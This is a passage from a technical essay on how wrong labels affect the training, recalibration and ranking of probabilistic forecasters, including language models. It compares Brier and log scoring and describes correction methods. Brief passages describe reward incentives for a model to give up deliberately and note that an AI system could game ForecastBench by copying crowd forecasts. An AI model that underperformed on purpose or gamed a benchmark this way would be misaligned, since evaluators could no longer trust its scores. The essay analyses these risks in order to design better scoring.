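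An unbounded penalty can also be safe. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives *p* for a correct answer and *p* + ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit, but both rewards are 0 at zero confidence, so a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a correct one. Accuracy under this reward was close to normal on most datasets but only 33% on the easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% when the reward was for correctness alone. This reward would also be a poor choice with an unreliable answer key, because the unlimited penalty would apply to confident correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

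Tan and colleagues also describe safe rewards in terms of a quiz that lets people leave questions blank. A correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. They prove that every safe reward is a weighted sum of the scores from such quizzes with different values of *t*, apart from fixed bonuses that never favour a wrong answer. The correctness-minus-Brier reward uses the weight 2(1 − *t*), which is largest for quizzes with mild penalties for wrong answers. A model that states zero confidence has in effect left every quiz blank, so it cannot gain by also answering wrongly.

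The plain correctness-minus-Brier reward gives little incentive to improve on very hard questions because its expected value is *q*². Raising the chance of success from 2% to 5% adds only 0.002 to the expected reward, compared with 0.03 under correctness alone. Making a correct answer worth 2 instead of 1 adds another 0.03 to that gain without changing the best confidence to state.

### Corrupted answer keys

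None of these comparisons of scoring rules varied the share of wrong labels. Tan and colleagues list errors in judging correctness as a limitation. Damani and colleagues found that such errors could make training on maths problems unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. The evidence that training with Brier works at least as well as training with log therefore comes from data with relatively few wrong labels, and the case for Brier when labels are wrong rests on the arithmetic of the updates.

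Two studies from April 2026 corrupted the answer keys, but they rewarded only correctness and did not ask for a stated confidence. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong key. If the model never produces the wrong answer in the key, all its attempts get a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on training. If the model sometimes produces that answer, training reinforces the mistake.

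Before training, Qwen3-4B had an average accuracy of 24.8% on six benchmarks. After training on 800 maths problems with the first kind of error in the answer keys, it scored 44.5% with 10% of the keys wrong, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. Training therefore raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points even when half the keys were wrong.

Yang and colleagues also tried repairing the keys during training. Their method replaces a key with the model's own most common answer if that answer has been consistent over time and its share of the attempts is growing. With this method, accuracy was between 44.4% and 44.9% at all three error rates. It works because a maths answer that keeps recurring is usually right. It would be a bad idea for event forecasts, because it would replace surprising but true outcomes with the conventional view. It is also risky if the model has to state its confidence, because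 the new key marks the model's most common answer as correct even when it is wrong.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 90% of the answer keys for two families of models. Qwen models tolerated this well on maths and science, but they got worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in their training text, once at least half of the keys were wrong. Llama models got worse on maths at the same error rates. Their training rewards were almost the same at every error rate, which suggests that the models were memorizing the keys, including the wrong ones. Llama models became more robust if they first learned from examples with written-out reasoning.

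These results probably understate the harm of wrong keys. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as correct ones. They also found that Qwen models learned nearly as much maths from eight problems as from 2,048. Much of the improvement may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had, which does not require many correct keys. Calibration is different because the model is supposed to learn the share of answers marked correct.

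### What an unreliable checker does to stated confidence

Suppose that the checker, whether an answer key, a program or another model, gives the wrong verdict with probability ε. The chance that it marks an answer correct is then the recorded probability *q̃*, as with any other wrong label, and the expected correctness-minus-Brier reward becomes

*q̃*² − (*p* − *q̃*)².

The best confidence to state is now *q̃*. Since *q̃* rises with *q* for any ε below one half, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, but its incentive to do so is weaker. Raising the chance of being right from 60% to 70% increases the expected reward by 0.13 with a perfect checker, 0.11 with a 5% error rate and 0.07 with a 20% error rate.

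Real checkers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. A program that looks for an exact match will reject correct answers in unexpected wording but hardly ever accept a wrong one. A lenient model acting as judge may do the opposite. With ε₁ as the chance of rejecting a correct answer and ε₀ as the chance of accepting a wrong one, the best confidence is ε₀ + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)*q*:

| True chance of being correct | 5% errors of both kinds | 10% of correct answers rejected | 10% of wrong answers accepted |
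|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Lenient checking is the more dangerous fault if people use the stated confidence to decide which answers to trust, because it makes hopeless answers look plausible. Testing the model with the same checker won't reveal either distortion. The checker marks a share *q̃* of the model's answers as correct, so a model that states *q̃* will appear perfectly calibrated.

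Yang and colleagues found that a wrong key has no effect on training if no attempt matches it, but here it does. Every answer counts as wrong, so the reward is −*p*². The attempts with the lowest confidence then have positive advantages, and training reinforces low confidence. If 10% of the keys are wrong in this way and the model can't tell which, its best confidence is 0.9*q*, the same as with a checker that rejects a tenth of correct answers.

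Checker errors can also change which answer the model prefers, if the checker misjudges some answers more often than others. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct, but its form is unusual and the checker rejects it 30% of the time when it is correct. Its chance of being marked correct is then 42%. The model would get a higher expected reward from an answer in a standard form that has a 50% chance of being correct and that the checker always judges correctly. Changing the scoring rule for the confidence won't fix this, because a reward for correctness alone has the same fault.

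With an unsafe reward, a checker that rejects correct answers increases the incentive to fail deliberately. An exact-match program never accepts "Unknown", so that answer with zero confidence still earns exactly 0, while honest attempts earn less than they should. Under the doubled Brier term, giving up earns more than an honest attempt when the model's chance of being correct is below 50%. Under the log term, the threshold is 65%. If the checker rejects 10% of correct answers, these thresholds rise to 56% and 72%. Under the plain Brier term, giving up never earns more than an honest attempt.

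If we know the checker's error rates, for example from re-checking samples of the answers it accepted and rejected, we can apply forward correction to the stated confidence. Then *q* is once again the best confidence to state. As with classifiers, underestimating the error rates is safer than overestimating them.

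## Recalibrating a trained model on labels that contain errors

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities using held-out labelled examples, without changing the model itself. It can be applied to a language model's stated confidence as well as to a classifier's output. It can be more sensitive to wrong labels than training is. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, corrupted 20% of the labels used to train and recalibrate a classifier of skin lesions. Accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.8%, but recalibration raised the calibration error from 4.8 to 19.1 percentage points.

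### Temperature scaling

The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's logits by a single number *T*, the temperature. For a yes/no question with logit *z*, the new probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)). A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards one half, and a temperature below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers usually choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out labels. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

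Suppose a yes/no classifier gives each of its answers a confidence of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, so it is well calibrated. If 5% of the held-out labels are flipped at random, its answers match the labels only 94.1% of the time, and it looks overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. The logit of 0.99 is 4.60 and the logit of 0.941 is 2.77, so fitting a temperature to these labels gives 4.60/2.77, or 1.66, which lowers every confidence from 0.99 to 0.941. On true labels, the expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.089 and the expected Brier loss from 0.0099 to 0.0123.

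A model that was right only 94.1% of the time would produce the same results on perfect labels, and for that model 1.66 would be the correct temperature. We can't tell which of the two models we have by collecting more held-out labels of the same quality.

### Where log and Brier choose different temperatures

Fitting the temperature with the Brier score instead of log loss also gives 1.66. Both losses are lowest when the adjusted confidence equals the recorded frequency, and one temperature can achieve that exactly when there is only one confidence level.

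With several levels it usually can't. At a 5% error rate, matching the recorded frequency takes a temperature of 1.12 for a calibrated forecast of 0.7, 1.21 for 0.9, 1.66 for 0.99 and 2.36 for 0.999. Any single temperature is a compromise, and the scoring rule decides which forecasts it favours. Suppose half the model's forecasts are 0.99 and half are 0.7, all of them calibrated:

| True probability | Recorded frequency | After log fit (*T* = 1.56) | After Brier fit (*T* = 1.28) |
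|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.973 |
| 0.70 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 0.660 |

The log fit weights each gap between forecast and recorded frequency in proportion to the logit, so the forecasts of 0.99 dominate. The Brier fit multiplies this weight by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 21 times as large at 0.7 as at 0.99. The log fit nearly matches the recorded frequency of the 0.99 forecasts, but it lowers the others to well below both their true probability and their recorded frequency.

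Recalibrating on labels with symmetric errors does less damage with the Brier score than with the log score, because these errors distort predictions near 0 and 1 most, and Brier gives those predictions little weight. If the labels were correct and the model were overconfident at 0.99, that low weight would also leave most of the overconfidence in place.

### Measuring calibration with wrong labels

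If each binary label is flipped with probability ε, a calibrated confidence of *p* appears too high by ε(2*p* − 1). When ε is 5%, the gap is 4.9 percentage points at a confidence of 0.99 and 2 points at 0.7. At the same error rate, a model that gives a confidence of 0.941 and is right 99% of the time is underconfident but will look perfectly calibrated.

A team that fits and tests on labels with the same errors may see an improvement where there is none. Hanada and Futami (2026) show this in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, using photographs that three people had each classified. They grouped the classes into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating to the average of the three answers cut the calibration error measured against those answers from 2.8 points to 0.5, but increased the error measured against the reference labels.

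If we know the error rate, we can correct the measurement by working back from the recorded accuracy to the true one. For *K* classes and symmetric errors, Penso's formula for a group of predictions with similar confidence is

true accuracy = (recorded accuracy − ε/(*K* − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(*K* − 1)).

In the yes/no example this gives (0.941 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.99. We need to know how many labels in each group are wrong, but not which ones. The correction magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) for yes/no questions. Measured calibration error is also rarely zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because random gaps in either direction add to it. In a simulation by Hanada and Futami with 8,000 examples, three annotators and estimated error rates, the corrected measure averaged 1.3 points for a perfectly calibrated model.

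### When annotators really disagree

Majority votes hide real disagreement about ambiguous items, which makes the fitted temperature too low, whereas random errors make it too high.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* measures this effect on four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human answers for each small photograph, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, on whether one sentence follows from the other. The other two datasets contain skin images, with simulated annotators whose rates of confusion follow clinical reports. The experiments fitted the temperature by log loss to the majority votes, to the full spread of answers, or to one randomly chosen answer per item. They then measured calibration error, in percentage points, against randomly drawn answers:

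| Dataset and model | No recalibration | Majority votes | All answers | One random answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

On CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with all the annotators' answers. More flexible methods did not help when they used majority votes, since they only fitted the wrong target more closely. One random answer per item works about as well as all of them because the expected log loss is the same, so a team with a fixed budget can label more items once each. The gains on the skin images are less certain because the simulated annotators' confusion depends only on the class, not on how hard the image is.

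Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, also found that fitting to labels chosen by vote gives temperatures that are too low, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The temperature fitted to the full spread of answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to single labels. Those ratios probably overstate the effect of voting, because the two fits also used different scoring rules and different items. Dogah fitted one temperature by log loss on an ordinary validation set and the other by Brier score on the test data, which for ChaosNLI consist of unusually ambiguous sentences.

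The choice between majority votes and individual answers depends on why the annotators differ. If three annotators each make independent mistakes on 5% of clear photographs, their majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time, so voting cleans the labels well. Fitting to one randomly chosen answer per photograph would restore the 5% error rate and make the model too cautious. If the annotators differ because the right answer is unclear, voting discards information that the forecast should reflect.

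Asking fresh experts to re-examine a sample of the disputed items helps distinguish labelling mistakes from real ambiguity, because the experts will tend to correct mistakes but keep disagreeing about ambiguous items. It also matters what the forecast is meant to predict. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is a melanoma, even when dermatologists disagree about the photograph. A model calibrated to their answers predicts what a dermatologist would say, which may differ from the chance of cancer.

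### Corrections that use the error rate

Penso's noise-aware version of temperature scaling chooses the temperature that brings the model's confidence closest to the corrected accuracy in each group. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, for ResNet-50 networks with 20% symmetric errors in the held-out labels and a known error rate:

| Images | No recalibration | Clean labels | Wrong labels, uncorrected | Wrong labels, corrected |
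|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.4 |

In all three cases, ordinary temperature scaling was worse than no recalibration. The correction recovered all or nearly all of the benefit of clean labels for the X-rays and the colon tissue, but only about a third of it for the skin lesions. It was less reliable when Penso estimated the error rates from the training data. On the full chest X-ray dataset, where more than 60% of images show no disease, 5% label errors led to a calibration error of 5.9 points with ordinary scaling, 12.8 with the correction using estimated rates, and 4.3 with the correction using the true rates. Penso attributes the poor result with estimated rates to the unequal class sizes, for which there was no reliable way to estimate the rates.

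Hanada and Futami instead estimate the label error rates from agreement among three or more independent annotators, or two if the model's scores can divide the items into groups with different shares of true positives. They assume that each annotator's chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. They then apply backward correction to the labels and restrict the fitted parameters so that the corrected log loss can't decrease without bound.

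One test of correcting for label errors during recalibration used four tabular datasets with simulated annotators. On census income data, the model started with a calibration error of 6.6 points. Temperature scaling on the uncorrected labels raised the error to 12.2, while temperature scaling with the correction lowered it to 3.0. On a medical survey dataset, however, corrected temperature scaling raised the error from 10.7 to 12.1 points. Even with a perfect correction, temperature scaling can't fix a model whose probabilities are all too high or all too low. Corrected Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the rescaled logit, lowered the error to 3.4.

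Forward correction also works for temperature scaling, and it keeps the log loss bounded. We fit the temperature by scoring ε + (1 − 2ε)*p* instead of *p*, which gives a temperature of exactly 1 in the 0.99 example. If we assume an error rate of 4% instead of 5%, the temperature is 1.19, still much better than the 1.66 we get without correction. If we assume 6%, the temperature falls towards zero and every forecast becomes a certainty, so underestimating the error rate is again safer than overestimating it.

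### A method that needs no error rate

In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give less weight to held-out labels to which the model assigned low probability, so they don't need to estimate the error rate. They then use isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old probabilities to new ones. They tested the method on nine small tabular tasks, using random forests that had also trained on corrupted labels. With 20% errors, the calibration error was 19.7 points before recalibration, 15.1 after ordinary isotonic regression and 7.4 with the weights. With 40% errors, the weighted version did worse than no recalibration. When most of the errors were positives mislabelled as negatives, the weighted version lowered the calibration error but raised the log loss from 0.428 to 0.450.

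The weights depend on the model already being roughly right. If a model forecasts 0.99 every time and is right 99% of the time, but 5% of labels are wrong, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a label that contradicts the forecast a tenth of the weight of one that agrees with it. The new confidence is 0.994, close to the true rate. But if the labels were all correct and the model were right only 94.1% of the time, the data would look the same, and the formula would still raise the model's confidence to 0.994. The method is therefore a poor choice for a model suspected of overconfidence.

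### How much clean data is enough

The safest approach is to have experts re-check a random sample of held-out items and fit the temperature on those alone. The sample can be quite small, because there is only one number to estimate. For a calibrated model, the standard error of 1/*T* after a log-loss fit on *n* clean examples is about 1/√(*n* × average of *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)). For the equal mix of 0.99 and 0.7 forecasts, that is 2.36/√*n*. We can compare this with the bias in 1/*T* from fitting on an unlimited number of uncorrected labels:

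| Label error rate | Temperature from uncorrected labels | Clean examples at which sampling error equals the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.13 | about 430 |
| 2% | 1.25 | about 140 |
| 5% | 1.56 | about 40 |

With fewer clean examples than this, the sampling error is typically larger than the bias they remove. Four times as many would cut the sampling error to half the bias. These sizes are realistic, since on CIFAR-10H, methods that used annotators' individual answers needed only about 250 examples for their results to stabilize.

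A model whose forecasts are nearly all extreme needs a larger clean sample, because its mistakes are rare. If it is right 99% of the time, a clean sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and fitting with either scoring rule would then push the temperature towards zero. With 300 examples the chance is 5%. A lower limit on the temperature keeps it from falling that far.

For such a model, it again takes less work to re-check only the surprising labels. In the 0.99 example with 5% errors, about 59 of every 1,000 labels contradict the model. Re-checking those 59 would reveal about 50 wrong labels and nine or ten real mistakes by the model. It would miss about one model mistake in every 2,000 items, where the label is wrong in the same way as the model. This fails if the labels came from a similar model that shares its errors, so a sample of the labels that agree with the model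 needs re-checking too.

If only a few items can be re-checked, it is better to fit the temperature on all the held-out labels using forward correction, with a cautiously low label error rate, and save the re-checked items for testing the result. A hundred randomly chosen items with a confidence near 0.99 make a useful test. A model that is right 99% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting three or more wrong, while one that is right only 94.1% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting fewer than three wrong. If the recalibrated model does no better than the original on the re-checked items, the temperature should be set back to 1.

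## Scoring and ranking forecasters against a faulty answer key

Wrong labels can change who comes first in a ranking of forecasters, and the scoring rule affects how easily that happens.

Suppose that the true answer to every question on a test is "yes" and that 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a realistic rate for automatically settled forecasting questions. Forecaster A says 0.999 every time, B says 0.95 and C says 0.98. These are their average losses:

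| Forecaster | Log, recorded labels | Brier, recorded labels | Log, true labels | Brier, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.999) | 0.139 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| B (0.95) | 0.110 | 0.0205 | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| C (0.98) | 0.098 | 0.0196 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

On the true labels, A scores much better than B under both rules. On the recorded labels, the log score ranks B above A, while the Brier score still ranks A above B by a small margin. Under the log score, a wrong label adds 3.9 more to A's penalty than to B's, and a correct label adds 0.050 less. A therefore needs 78 correct labels to make up for each wrong one, compared with 38 under the Brier score. As a result, the log score ranks A above B only if fewer than about 1.3% of labels are wrong, and the Brier score only if fewer than about 2.5% are.

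Brier ranks constant forecasts by their distance from the recorded frequency, which is 0.98 here. It puts A and B in the right order because A happens to be closer to 0.98 than B. C forecasts exactly 0.98 and beats A under both rules. Any constant forecast between 0.961 and 0.999 beats A under Brier, and any between about 0.91 and 0.999 beats A under the log score, so fewer inferior forecasters can overtake A under Brier.

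On a short test, the ranking also depends on how many errors the key happens to contain. With 100 questions, A has about a 40% chance of beating B under the log score and a 68% chance under Brier.

Brier's advantage over the log score is bigger when the test also includes ordinary questions. Suppose 100 questions are like the ones above, and on the rest the true probability is 0.7, A says 0.7 and C says 0.6. A is better on both kinds of question, but the wrong labels on the near-certain ones put A behind C on those. On average, five ordinary questions are enough to put A ahead overall under Brier, compared with about 230 under the log score.

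Near-certain questions are common. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and similar sites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that half of those questions had a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

### How forecasting platforms keep score

Metaculus, a site where people forecast public events, bases its scores on the log rule. It explains that it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the log score is more sensitive than Brier. According to its *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes/no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, so A's 0.999 is the most extreme forecast allowed. This limit prevents infinite losses, but B still overtakes A at a 2% error rate.

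The site rescales the log score into a "Baseline score", which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. If the key is wrongly "no", A scores −897 and B scores −332. If it is correctly "yes", they score +99.9 and +92.6. The average Baseline score on resolved yes/no questions was +13 in November 2023, so one score of −897 cancels the gains from 69 average questions. Averaging over the life of each question reduces this loss, because a forecaster who moves to 99.9% only for the last tenth of that time takes a tenth of the penalty.

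On questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every forecast. This is close to forward correction for a key in which about 1% of the answers are wrong and the wrong ones could fall anywhere in the allowed range. Metaculus presents it only as a way to prevent extreme scores, but it also limits the damage from errors in the key.

Tournament rankings use the "Peer score", which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the same question. If A said 99.9% and the others all said 95%, a question wrongly resolved "no" would give A a score of −391, lowering A's average over a 350-question season by about 1.1 points. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, estimates that the best general-purpose models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a single wrong label could hide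 a month of progress.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 38% of the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament capped their forecasts, which limits the penalty when an extreme forecast is scored as wrong. Among the winners, capping correlated with higher scores (0.48). The survey had only 39 respondents, and a cap also protects a bot from its own mistakes, such as relying on old news, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from protection against errors in the answer key.

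Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score. Its *FAQ* describes Brier's original version, which runs from 0 to 2. The site's leaderboards take the difference between a forecaster's score and the crowd's median score and multiply it by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the Brier score. Many of its questions take months or years to resolve, so a market question that is still open gets a provisional score, the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd's probability is right, this ranks forecasters in the same order as their expected Brier scores, without the randomness of a single outcome. If it is wrong, forecasters are scored against a wrong probability rather than a wrongly recorded outcome. Paleka and colleagues point out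 that an AI system can score almost perfectly on open questions by looking up and copying the crowd's forecast.

### Scores relative to a crowd or a market

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores, which works only if they all answer the same questions. It switched to a difficulty-adjusted score for this reason, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. On market questions in the main tournament, the adjustment amounts to subtracting the market's Brier loss from the forecaster's.

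Subtracting the market's loss helps a forecaster who by chance was given more faulty questions than a rival. If A forecasts 0.999, the market is at 0.98 and the answer is wrongly recorded as "no", A's Brier loss falls from 0.998 to 0.038. A's log loss falls from 6.9 to 3.0, which is still large. But if everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction lowers every forecaster's loss by the same amount and can't change the ranking. Neither this adjustment nor the Peer score would put A back ahead of C.

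Differences between the best forecasters are now small enough for a few wrong labels to matter. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Dominus, the superforecasters beat the market by an average of 0.0173 on market questions, and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, beat it by 0.0220.

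The superforecasters' average comes from only 57 questions. If they had given one of them a probability of 0.02 and the market had given it 0.05, wrongly marking the answer as "yes" would reduce their lead over the market by 0.001. Cassi's system answered different questions, so the error would not affect its score and would account for about a fifth of the gap between it and the superforecasters.

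### Disputed and annulled questions

Platforms can also leave doubtful questions out of the scores. Metaculus does this by resolving a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question did not anticipate them. It can also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong. For the most important questions, it names a person or group in advance to decide the answer.

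Good Judgment Open may void a question when there is substantial controversy about the outcome, and it reviews a source's data if they contain an obvious error that would change the answer. It cites a United Nations report that overstated a figure for Pakistan a thousandfold. The agency corrected the figure after the site contacted it.

When a statistics office makes an ordinary revision to a published growth figure, Good Judgment Open normally keeps the answer based on the original figure, while ForecastBench resolves questions drawn from datasets using the latest data. Good Judgment Open's forecasters know they are predicting the first release, so the original figure is the correct answer to the question they were asked. But it is a noisy label for judging how well they forecast actual economic growth.

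For market questions, ForecastBench uses the resolution from the platform that posted the question, so it inherits that platform's mistakes. One of its sources is Polymarket, which Paleka and colleagues say has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial resolutions.

Voiding questions can itself distort a ranking if surprising outcomes attract more disputes than expected ones. Suppose many events each have a 90% chance of happening, and a site voids half of the questions whose events don't happen but none of the others. The event will have happened in 94.7% of the remaining questions, so under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster who honestly said 0.9 would lose to one who said 0.947. To avoid this, a site would have to decide whether a question is flawed without considering how surprising the answer was. Metaculus partly does this by requiring stronger evidence for complaints about a question's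 wording that nobody raised while the question was open.

### Skill on rare events

Brier's low sensitivity to extreme forecasts can distort rankings even when every label is correct. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts all the rare-event questions perfectly but says 0.5 on all the even-odds questions, for an average Brier loss of 0.125. Another says 0.05 on every rare-event question but does better than chance on the even-odds questions, lowering the loss there from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average loss is about 0.10, which looks much better.

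Switching to the log score narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the order. If the second forecaster's even-odds forecasts are calibrated and all equally confident, the average log scores are 0.347 and 0.338. Perfect knowledge of the rare events lowers the average Brier score 48% as much as the better forecasts on the even-odds questions do, and the average log score 92% as much. For events that happen 1% of the time, the figures would be 10% for Brier and 26% for the log score.

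Label errors remove much, but not all, of the log score's advantage in rewarding knowledge of rare events. Suppose the expert on rare events always forecasts 0.001 or 0.999 to avoid an infinite loss. If 2% of labels are wrong, the value of that expertise drops to 57% of the value of the other forecaster's skill under the log score, while it stays at 48% under Brier.

Brier scores also depend on how predictable the questions are, as Hoessly showed with simulated patients. ForecastBench's adjustment corrects for this within a leaderboard, but its published figures still depend on the average difficulty of the question pool. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed. The score fell because the pool had become harder.

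That scale is the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100% × (1 − √(average Brier score)). Always forecasting 0.5 gives 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The square root makes the index very sensitive to label errors near the top of the scale. Without the difficulty adjustment, 2% wrong labels would lower a perfect forecaster's index to 86%.

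Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew that claim in March 2026 after readers objected. With a single question, the index is the absolute loss reversed so that higher is better, and it therefore rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. With ten independent questions, the incentive to exaggerate is already small. ForecastBench averages the losses before taking the square root, so it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score would. Taking the square root of each question's loss first would rank them by absolute loss.

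### Corrections from weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long studied faulty answer keys, because rain gauges, radar and eyewitness reports are all sometimes wrong. Ferro's 2017 paper on observation error points out that scores change with the quality of the observations, so forecasts can seem to improve when only the instruments have. In the example with A, B and C, lowering the error rate from 4% to 2% would halve A's log loss, from 0.277 to 0.139, with no change in A's forecasts.

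Ferro proposes an error-corrected score, which for yes/no outcomes is the same as backward correction. With a known error rate of 2%, the corrected averages for A, B and C match their averages on the true labels, so A comes first under both rules. On a test of 100 questions, correction raises A's chance of beating B from 40% to 86% under the log score, and from 68% to 95% under Brier.

Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, treat the truth as hidden and average the score over its possible values, weighting each by its probability given the observation. Their main examples are measured quantities such as wind speed, but the method also applies to yes/no questions. If 95% of true answers are "yes" and 2% of labels are wrong, a recorded "no" has a 72% chance of being correct, so the corrected loss is 72% of the ordinary loss for "no" plus 28%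 of the loss for "yes".

Unlike an error-corrected score, this score can't go below zero, and a surprising label has less influence on it. But it depends on an assumption about how often the true answer is "yes", which may not hold for every group of questions. If the assumed figure is 95% but some events are certain, the best-scoring forecast for those events is 0.985, barely closer to 1 than the 0.98 that scores best without any correction. Ferro's correction is therefore safer for ranking forecasters who specialise in near-certain events, if the test is long enough to average out the extra variation it adds.

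Bessac and Naveau also warn that a few extreme scores can make an average misleading. Log losses on a faulty key are a clear example, so it helps to look at the largest losses as well as the average.

### A reporting procedure

An evaluator should publish both the log and Brier scores. When the two rank forecasters differently, the cause is often a few extreme forecasts, which are worth examining. Both scores can also give the same wrong order, as they do for A and C.

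Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration too, but it is a poor basis for ranking because uninformative forecasts can be calibrated. In their example, one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. But one who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest gets a better (lower) score under both rules. The log scores are 0.032 against 0.056, and the Brier scores are 0.0085 against 0.0099.

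The next figure to report for each forecaster is the share of total log loss that comes from the worst 1% of questions. This share is 50% for A and 27% for B. It would be about 6% for a perfect forecaster on a test with correct labels and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. A high share shows that the result depends on a few labels, which someone should check. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because a calibrated forecaster who always says 0.999 would have a share of nearly 90% on correct labels.

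Anyone re-checking those labels should do so for every forecaster, regardless of whom a correction would help. On a test of 1,000 questions with 20 wrong labels, A's ten worst-scoring questions (the worst 1%) are all mislabelled. Correcting only those ten lowers A's log loss to 0.070 and B's to 0.081, which puts A ahead. The checkers should not see the forecasts, and they should also re-check a random sample of the other questions, which can reveal wrong labels that happened to match a bad forecast.

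Leaving competitors to check the answer key would bias the ranking. In the survey of bot makers, *AI forecasting in 2026* found that two-thirds of the winners reviewed their bots' results by hand, and the maker of a leading open-source bot goes through its biggest misses every month. These reviews are good for finding bugs, but they would reveal only the errors in the key that hurt the reviewer's own bot. If competitors can appeal wrong labels, those who examine their losses most carefully will gain the most.

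The final step is to recompute the ranking with error-corrected scores for several plausible error rates. For A, B and C, with "no" recorded on 2% of questions, the results are:

| Assumed error rate | Order under log | Order under Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| 1% | C, A, B | A, C, B |
| 2% | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 4% | A, C, B | A, C, B |

In this table, B's lead over A under the log score disappears if as few as 1% of the labels are wrong, and under both rules the order of A and C depends on the error rate. For each assumed rate, the evaluator should also resample the questions many times and report how often the order changes. A lead that often disappears on resampling is too small to support a ranking, even if every label is correct.

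The range of error rates should come from re-checking randomly chosen questions, preferably with a separate estimate for near-certain ones. As in training, setting these rates too low is safer than setting them too high. At an assumed rate of 4%, A's corrected log loss is −0.15, although log loss on true labels cannot be negative. At that rate, a forecaster who said 0.999999 would also rank above A. A clearly negative average corrected loss on a long test suggests that the assumed error rate is too high for those questions.

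## When someone chooses which labels to corrupt

Random label errors affect confident and cautious forecasts alike. Someone who wants a particular result will corrupt the labels where an error does the most damage, and which labels those are depends on the scoring rule.

### The cost of one flip

Suppose an event happened and a forecaster had given it a probability *p*. Changing the record from "yes" to "no" raises the forecaster's loss by

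Brier: *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1

log: −ln(1 − *p*) + ln *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

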